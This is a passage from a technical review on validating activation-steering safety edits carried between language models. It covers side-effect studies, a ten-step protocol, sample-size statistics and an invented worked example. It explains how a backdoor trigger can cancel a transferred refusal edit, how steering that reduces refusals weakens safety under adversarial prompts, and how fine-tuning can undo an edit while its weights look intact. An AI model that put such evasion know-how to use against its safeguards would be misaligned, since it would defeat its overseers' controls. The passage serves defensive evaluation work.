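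In a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, a collapse distorted the result. In the agent, the effect reached nearly 100% at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where the output was mostly incoherent. The fitted curve put the agent's midpoint 20 units above the chat's, but the raw data crossed the halfway mark about 4 units below it. Pinto excluded this case.

These directions were found in the same model they were used to edit, so an edit transferred from another model is subject to the map's errors as well as any change of setting. The agent test also has to score tool calls, not just written refusals.

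### How much damage steering does

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest evaluation. It compares 23 methods for bringing one of 500 concepts into a model's answers, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and 15 measures that include fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and truthfulness. No activation-steering method, on either model, expressed the concepts better than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall.

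The table shows three methods on the smaller model, scored on a scale from 0 to 2. The second number in each cell is for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts its strength from token to token.

| Method | Gain in concept expression, English / other | Loss of relevance, English / other | Loss of fluency, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
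| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

For the difference of means, the method behind most transferred edits, the effect was the same in the other languages but the damage more than doubled. Someone who rechecked only the intended effect would have missed the added damage. A refusal edit may do less harm of this kind, because the concepts tested were mostly unrelated to safety, and forcing an arbitrary topic into an answer makes the answer less relevant. The result still suggests using an extra baseline for any transferred edit: prompting the target model to behave as intended.

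In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five methods for stopping models from refusing harmless requests that sound harmful, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They checked for damage to general abilities, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of harmful requests under adversarial prompts. On harmless requests like those used to build the edits, all the methods made the models answer more often, by 4 to 32 percentage points. On a second set of harmless requests, answers increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and method, but one method reduced them by 21 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The edits mostly preserved general abilities and changed the safety score on plainly harmful requests by between −10 and +5 points. Under adversarial prompts, however, safety fell in all 20 combinations.

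The researchers had chosen the strengths partly to preserve refusal, but they measured refusal only on plainly harmful requests. The tuning therefore protected refusal of those requests and little else. An edit that strengthens refusal also needs to be tested on harmless requests in alarming language and harmful requests in unfamiliar forms.

### Rare triggers

An adversarial test set can include known kinds of attack, but a backdoor's trigger may be a phrase that nobody has thought to test. Oozeer and colleagues could check whether their edits removed a backdoor because they knew the trigger.

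A backdoor can defeat a transferred safety edit that passes ordinary tests. Suppose a model refuses a request when r·h, the component of its activation along the refusal direction, exceeds 5. Harmful test prompts bring r·h to 3 and the edit adds 4, so the model refuses them all. If a trigger phrase lowers r·h by 6, a harmful prompt containing it ends up at 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, and the model complies. When measured without the trigger, recovery, comparisons with random directions, coverage and KL divergence on neutral text are the same whether or not the model has the backdoor.

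Testing more ordinary prompts doesn't rule out failures caused by a trigger. If 10,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test set, and someone who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt.

The edit could instead set r·h to a fixed value, which would cancel the trigger's effect at that layer however large the effect is. But this would also make the model refuse harmless requests, and it wouldn't help against a backdoor that acts along another direction or in a later layer.

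Only a test that includes the backdoor's trigger can directly show the failure. An experimenter can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the target model and check whether the transferred edit still works when the trigger is present. If it does, the edit withstands that backdoor, but others might still defeat it.

### Safety behaviour spread over several directions

Siu and colleagues cite work suggesting that refusal occupies several dimensions. A single transferred direction may therefore protect against only some kinds of request.

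Suppose refusal of violent requests depends on one direction and refusal of fraud requests on another, perpendicular to it. If 90% of the harmful prompts used to build the edit involve violence and 10% involve fraud, the difference of means is proportional to (0.9, 0.1), so the edit moves activations nine times as far along the violence direction as along the fraud direction. On a test set with the same mixture, the edit could fail on every fraud request and still score 90%.

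A transferred edit can work for some kinds of harm and fail for others. Recovery can't reveal this gap, because a native edit built from the same prompts has it too, and neither can a high cosine similarity between the transferred and native directions. Reporting results separately for each kind of harm would reveal it, provided that the test has enough prompts of each kind, including kinds absent from the construction data. If the edit fails on one kind, the experimenter can transfer a separate direction for it and test both directions together, since their side effects may add up.

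### Scoring by key phrases

Many studies count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't". But a steered model may use such a phrase and then comply, may repeat an apology incoherently, or may refuse in words that aren't on the list of phrases. The native edit is usually scored the same way, so recovery can look excellent even when both scores are wrong.

An error in even a simple scorer can have a large effect. Bhandari and Wade found that their program for reading final answers to mathematics problems had missed correct answers, and fixing it changed 1,644 scores. One Llama run had failed their quality check only because of this error.

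A language model used as a judge reads the whole answer, but it isn't a reliable reference either. In a test by Bonás and colleagues, two judges disagreed on 59% of 952 Llama-3.1-70B responses that contained possible harmful calls. Reading a random sample of answers, with and without the edit, can expose errors in both kinds of scorer. For agents, checking the resulting state of the system, such as whether a file still exists, is better than checking the text.

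### Changes to the target after validation

All of these tests apply to one version of the target, and its owner may later fine-tune it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built edits into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then trained the models further. One edit shortened answers by strengthening a direction d in the matrices W that write to the residual stream,

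W′ = W + a·ddᵀW,

where a sets the strength. They measured how much of the effect survived as

(L_base − L_tuned) / (L_base − L_edited),

where L is the average answer length in the original, further trained and newly edited model. (The study also tested an edit that weakened refusal.)

After further training on example answers, an average of 73% of the edit's effect remained. The effect survived in full or grew in the three Llama models but disappeared in SOLAR-10.7B, where the average answer went from 126.5 tokens to 72.1 after the edit and back to 128.2 after the training. The training never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit itself in any run, so inspecting SOLAR-10.7B's weights would have suggested that the edit was intact, and only repeating the behavioural test showed that it no longer worked.

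Fine-tuning can also interfere with an edit that acts while the model runs, by changing the activations that the map predicts. The experimenter can refit the map on unlabelled prompts run through the fine-tuned model, but then has to test again whether the edit works and what damage it does.

Compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer bits seems to disturb steering directions less. Bhandari and Wade recalculated each direction in 8-bit and 4-bit versions of their models. The cosines with the original directions were 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. When the steering effect on sentiment was equal, steering reduced mathematics accuracy about as much in the 8-bit models as in the originals. The 4-bit result was inconclusive. They didn't apply the original directions to the compressed models, but the high cosines suggest most of the effect would survive.

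A larger risk is that compression changes the model itself. Compressing Mistral to 4 bits, without any steering, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5%. Bonás and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B made harmful tool calls more often than the originals, while the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B made them less often. Testing the compressed model only with the edit can't separate these changes from the edit's effects, so the experimenter also has to test it without the edit.

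## A validation protocol, step by step

As of December 2026, there seems to be no agreed standard for validating a transferred safety edit, or even for validating steering within one model. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field has not yet agreed on what good standards are. Ostermann and colleagues list shared evaluation standards among the things steering still needs, and Yang and colleagues say existing evaluations cover the relevant questions only piecemeal.

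Some groups have published partial procedures. Luo and colleagues offer a six-step audit for steering within one model, and FaithSteer-BENCH, by Ding and colleagues, passes or fails an edit on control, general ability and robustness. Neither tests a map between models. The protocol below combines their rules with the checks from earlier sections. The steps that take the least work come first, so that most bad maps fail before anyone has to generate thousands of answers.

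| Step | Stop, or go back, if | Basis for the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the pass marks | No test could show the claim to be false | Judgement |
| 2. Confirm the edit in the source | It has little effect, or random directions do as well | Judgement (30 points for refusal) |
| 3. Separate the data | Any prompt has two roles | Evidence |
| 4. Measure held-out R² in each domain | Shuffled or rotated maps do as well in a domain the edit needs | Evidence for the controls, none for a fixed R² |
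| 5. Compute coverage | It is below 0.95 for refusal | Evidence for refusal only |
| 6. Replace activations and measure KL divergence | Another prompt's mapped activation does as well | Judgement |
| 7. Compare the carried edit with the native one and with controls | Recovery may be below 80%, or a family of controls does as well | Judgement for 80%, evidence for the controls |
| 8. Measure side effects | The loss may exceed the limit set in step 1 | Judgement |
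| 9. Test shifted and adversarial inputs | The worst set keeps less than 80% of the effect | Judgement |
| 10. List the events that require a new test | One of them occurs | Judgement |

Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. If an edit passes all ten steps, that supports only the claim written down in step 1.

### Before fitting the map

A testable claim specifies the behaviour, the kind of prompt, the exact version of the target and the smallest effect worth having. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes that papers also list the assumptions behind a causal claim and discuss what changes if they fail. For a transferred edit, one assumption is that the target's activations depend linearly on the source's for the prompts where the edit acts. If that is false, the coverage score in step 5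 means little, but the direct comparison in step 7 is still valid.

Step 2 is to check that the edit works in the source model and that any native edit used for comparison works in the target. Armstrong and colleagues accepted a model as a target for refusal only if its own direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points. The 30-point threshold is a judgement, but some minimum is necessary because recovery is calculated by dividing by the native effect. Running the edit in a second software library also helps. Shan did this for one selected test and reproduced all 12 effect estimates, so a bug in one library is an unlikely explanation for the results.

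Step 3 requires separate sets of prompts for defining the edit, fitting the map, tuning the strength and final testing. Mixing them can let meaningless maps pass. When *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured R² on the fitting texts, 80% of its meaningless maps passed with eight texts, and 20% still passed with 8,192. Variants of one prompt belong in the same set, or the test will contain near-copies of prompts used earlier.

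### Checking the map without labels

Step 4 is to check the map on each domain separately, because an average can hide a weak one. With 600 prompts spread over nine domains, Armstrong and colleagues obtained an average R² of 0.27 at middle depth from correctly paired activations and −1.44 from shuffled ones. But a map can beat a shuffled one and still transfer an edit only partially. Their general map had a higher R² of 0.47 and recovered only 54% of the refusal effect. If a map fails this step, the usual remedies are checking the pairing, trying other layers or adding texts. CKA can help choose the layers, but it has no threshold for passing.

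The coverage threshold in step 5 is the best-supported number in the table, but only for refusal. The tool-call direction of Bonás and colleagues worked with much lower coverage. A low score is therefore a reason to add unlabelled prompts of the kind the edit targets and refit the map. If no such prompts exist, the experimenter can continue, but failure in step 7 is more likely. Lowering the ridge penalty to raise the score doesn't count as a fix.

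The KL test in step 6 needs separate results for harmful prompts, similar harmless prompts and ordinary text. No study has established how low the KL divergence must be, so to pass, the mapped activation must give a much lower divergence than an activation from an unrelated prompt.

### Running the edit

Step 7 is the first step that uses the edit to change the target's behaviour, and it needs testing at more than one strength. The table shows how often the ten targets in Armstrong and colleagues' study refused harmless prompts at each strength, given as a multiple of typical activation length.

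| Direction | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 2% | 9% | 27% | 66% | 88% | 74% |
| Carried, map fitted with harmful and harmless instructions | 2% | 10% | 28% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Carried, general map | 2% | 7% | 21% | 45% | 62% | 53% |
| Random source direction through the general map | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

For the better map, recovery is 102% at a strength of 0.4 and 91% at 0.8. Reporting only the first figure would hide that the transferred edit levels off lower than the native one. At 1.2, even the native direction produces fewer refusals, because the outputs begin to break down.

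The experimenter chooses the strength on the tuning prompts and then keeps it fixed. The controls should include random source directions sent through the same map, with the same side effect as the real edit. A test as strict as Luo and colleagues' needs at least 299 directions in each of three families. Generating full answers for about 900 directions takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to compare the log-odds of refusing for all of them and generate answers for only a few.

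Log-odds can't replace a measure of behaviour in the final result. Luo and colleagues repeated their anti-sycophancy test on 1,024 new factual claims in three models. The average score moved towards the correct answer, as intended, in only one model, and accuracy did not measurably improve in any of them.

The 80% threshold for recovery is a convention, which Sadeghi and Becker also used. No study shows that an edit with higher recovery is safe or that one with lower recovery is useless.

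Step 8 should use a non-inferiority test instead of a standard of "no significant loss", because a small test will rarely find a significant loss even when there is one. In a non-inferiority test, the experimenter sets the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, in advance, and the edit passes only if the entire interval estimate for the loss is below it. Luo and colleagues set a margin of 10 points on questions where the user was right. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, human raters found a rise of 3 points, with a lower limit of −6, so the edit passed. Ding and colleagues allow a loss of 2 points in general ability, a margin they chose by inspecting development results.

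*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful extra test. The experimenter selects tasks on which the unedited model is at least 95% accurate, keeps the edit on throughout, and examines the new errors. If most of them are the answer the edit promotes, the edit is probably pushing that answer regardless of the question. For refusal, the equivalent tasks are harmless requests that the unedited target model almost always answers.

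Any automatic scorer also needs a pass mark. Luo and colleagues required their language-model judge to reach an F1 score (a measure of agreement with the human labels) of 0.80. The judge reached 0.56, so they based their main verdicts on human ratings.

For step 9, Ding and colleagues use the worst result across all shifted inputs instead of the average. On refusal questions, one steering method in Llama-2-13B kept 98% of its score on average but only 65% when the questions were in encoded text. Of eight combinations of model and method, only Gemma-7B with a difference-of-means direction passed their 80% robustness threshold.

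That pass is misleading. With the edit, Gemma's average probability of giving the intended answer to a two-option question was 0.58 on ordinary questions and 0.48 on encoded ones. The ratio is 83%, but 0.48 is no better than guessing. When an edit is weak, the ratio of raw scores can stay high even if the edit's effect disappears on shifted inputs. A fairer measure divides the edit's effect on shifted inputs by its effect on ordinary ones, each measured against the unedited model on the same inputs. The protocol's 80% mark refers to this measure.

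### Events that require a new test

Shan limits the conclusion to one revision of one model and two of its layers, a good model for any claim about a carried edit. No study establishes which later changes matter enough to require a new test, so the following list is a judgement:

- any change to the target's weights, including fine-tuning and compression
- a new system prompt, language, set of tools or way of sampling answers
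- a change to the edit's layer or strength, or a refitted map
- a newly discovered attack, or a failure in use that the tests should have caught

The process starts again with each new release of the target model. After fine-tuning or compressing the target, the experimenter can first repeat steps 7 to 9 with the old vector and refit the map only if the vector fails. A new system prompt or set of tools also requires repeating steps 7 to 9, starting with the strength. Luo and colleagues point out that side effects are matched only for the reference prompts, answer length and model settings used in the matching. If the source model changes but the carried vector stays the same, no steps need repeating.

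### Intervals and sample sizes

A study of many model pairs has fewer independent observations than pairs, because the pairs share models. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, each model appears in 20 of the 110 pairs, so one unusual model affects many results. They therefore resampled models at random with replacement and weighted each pair by how often its source and target were drawn. The resulting intervals were two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs.

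| General map | Average recovery | Interval, resampling models | Interval, resampling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54% | 37% to 70% | 47% to 59% |
| Science questions | 16% | −23% to 46% | 2% to 30% |

For science questions, resampling pairs would suggest that the general map helps, but the wider interval is too wide to show whether it does. A study of a single pair can resample only its test prompts, and its result is not evidence about other pairs.

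Prompts can also depend on one another. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that accounting for repeated answers to the same item can more than triple standard errors. Cárdenas Piepereit's activation test repeated each question three times, and its one positive result has an interval of 10% to 40%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. When questions were grouped, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

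Trying many options also makes a false positive more likely. If an experimenter tests 20 combinations of source, layer and map at the 5% level and none of them works, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method corrects for this. With m tests, the smallest p-value has to be below α/m, the next below α/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

Shan applied this correction to 36 candidates, counting those that couldn't be measured as having a p-value of 1. Five candidates passed on the first set of data and three on the second, but only one passed on both. Without the second set, Shan would also have reported the four that passed only on the first.

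Safety claims often rest on seeing no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 trials produce no failures, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. A service with a million such requests a day could still have 10,000 failures daily. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The trials also have to be independent. If a prompt always has the same outcome, sampling ten answers to each of 30 prompts gives 30 independent trials, not 300, and the limit is about 10% even with no failures.

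### An invented example

The models, numbers and decisions in this example are invented. A team has a refusal direction for model A and wants to use it in model B, which refuses 70% of harmful requests. The team writes down the claim that, in single-turn English chat, the direction transferred from A has at least 80% of the effect of B's own refusal direction. The team allows a rise of at most 3 percentage points in refusals of harmless requests and a drop of at most 2 points in the mathematics score.

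The direction works in A, and random directions don't. The team fits a ridge map on 5,000 ordinary questions. CKA is 0.86, compared with 0.01 when the texts are shuffled. Held-out R² averages 0.55 and is at least 0.38 in every domain, while shuffled and rotated maps score below zero in every domain. The map looks good by these measures.

Coverage reveals the problem. Of the refusal direction's squared length, 36% lies where the fitting texts vary strongly and the map keeps 98% of each component. The other 64% lies where they hardly vary, and the map keeps only 30%. The score is

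c = √(0.36 × 0.98² + 0.64 × 0.30²) ≈ 0.64,

well below 0.95. This doesn't prove that the edit would fail, but fixing it takes only 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts, without labels. The team adds them and refits the map with the same penalty. The map now keeps 95% of the weaker components, so

c = √(0.36 × 0.98² + 0.64 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.96.

Average R² rises only from 0.55 to 0.56. Replacing B's activation with the mapped one gives a KL divergence of 0.09 on harmful prompts, compared with 1.1 when the mapped activation comes from an unrelated prompt.

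The team sets the strength on separate prompts and runs the final test on 400 harmful requests. B refuses 280 without an edit, 376 with its native direction and 368 with the carried one. Recovery is

(368 − 280) / (376 − 280) = 88/96 ≈ 92%.

Both directions turn the same 84 answers into refusals. The native direction also turns 12 others into refusals, and the carried direction 4 others. Resampling the requests gives an interval of about 84% to 99% for recovery, which passes. In each of three control families, none of the 320 controls changes the log-odds as much as the carried direction does, so each p-value is 1/321, or 0.0031, just below the strictest Holm threshold of 0.01/3.

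On 500 harmless requests, half of which sound dangerous, the edit causes 8 new refusals (1.6%, with an upper limit of about 2.9%). On 1,000 mathematics problems, B loses 26 correct answers and gains 18, a net loss of 0.8 percentage points, with an upper limit of about 1.9. Both results pass narrowly, and both would probably have failed with half as many test items.

The edit raises refusals by 22 points on ordinary harmful requests and by 18 in the worst of four shifted sets, so it keeps 82% of its effect there. With only 200 requests in that set, the 18 points could be anywhere from 13 to 24, which makes this the least certain pass. B complies with none of 300 separate requests about weapons, so the team reports a failure rate "below about 1%". The team approves the edit for this version of B in single-turn English chat, and lists fine-tuning, compression and any new system prompt as reasons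 to test again.

### When validation costs more than transfer saves

The team in the example built a native edit for comparison, and it did slightly better than the transferred one, so the team could have used it instead. The main objection to validating transferred edits is that the test needs labels and a native reference in the target model, which the transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

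The objection is right for refusal, because 16 prompts of each kind are enough to build a good native direction. Rebuilding also makes steps 4 to 6 and the controls that go through the map unnecessary. The tests for side effects and shifted inputs are still needed, because a native edit can fail them too. Most of the labelled test set is therefore needed whether the edit is native or transferred.

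Carrying an edit over makes more sense when the native edit is hard to build. The labels may depend on how each model behaves, as with sycophancy, so someone would have to collect them again for the new model. The edit may rely on a component that takes a lot of compute to train, like the autoencoder Vitenko used, or the original labelled data may no longer be available.

In such cases, a small labelled test set can be enough to show a large effect. Suppose the transferred edit changes the outcome on 30 of 100 labelled prompts, and random directions change at most 2. The 95% interval for the edit runs from about 22% to 40%, so there is little doubt that it works. Showing that side effects stay within one or two percentage points still takes many hundreds of prompts, but these can be ordinary requests that need little labelling.

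A rough native edit can also serve as a reference. In experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, a direction built from 25 labelled questions in the target model had 86% of the full native effect on science questions. There is little reason to transfer an edit that can't beat a rough native one.

Without a native edit, the experimenter can't report recovery but can still measure the change in behaviour, compare it with controls and with a well-written prompt, and test for side effects. A failure is hard to interpret, because the map may be bad or the target may not respond to any such direction. Carrying a second edit that has a native version, such as refusal, can show that the map and the code work in general. The first edit could still carry badly, since the maps between the two Gemma models carried German well and Czech hardly at all. A defensible claim would be, for example, that on the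 tested prompts and in one version of the target, the carried direction reduced harmful tool calls from 20% to 8%, and no random direction sent through the map reduced them below 18%.
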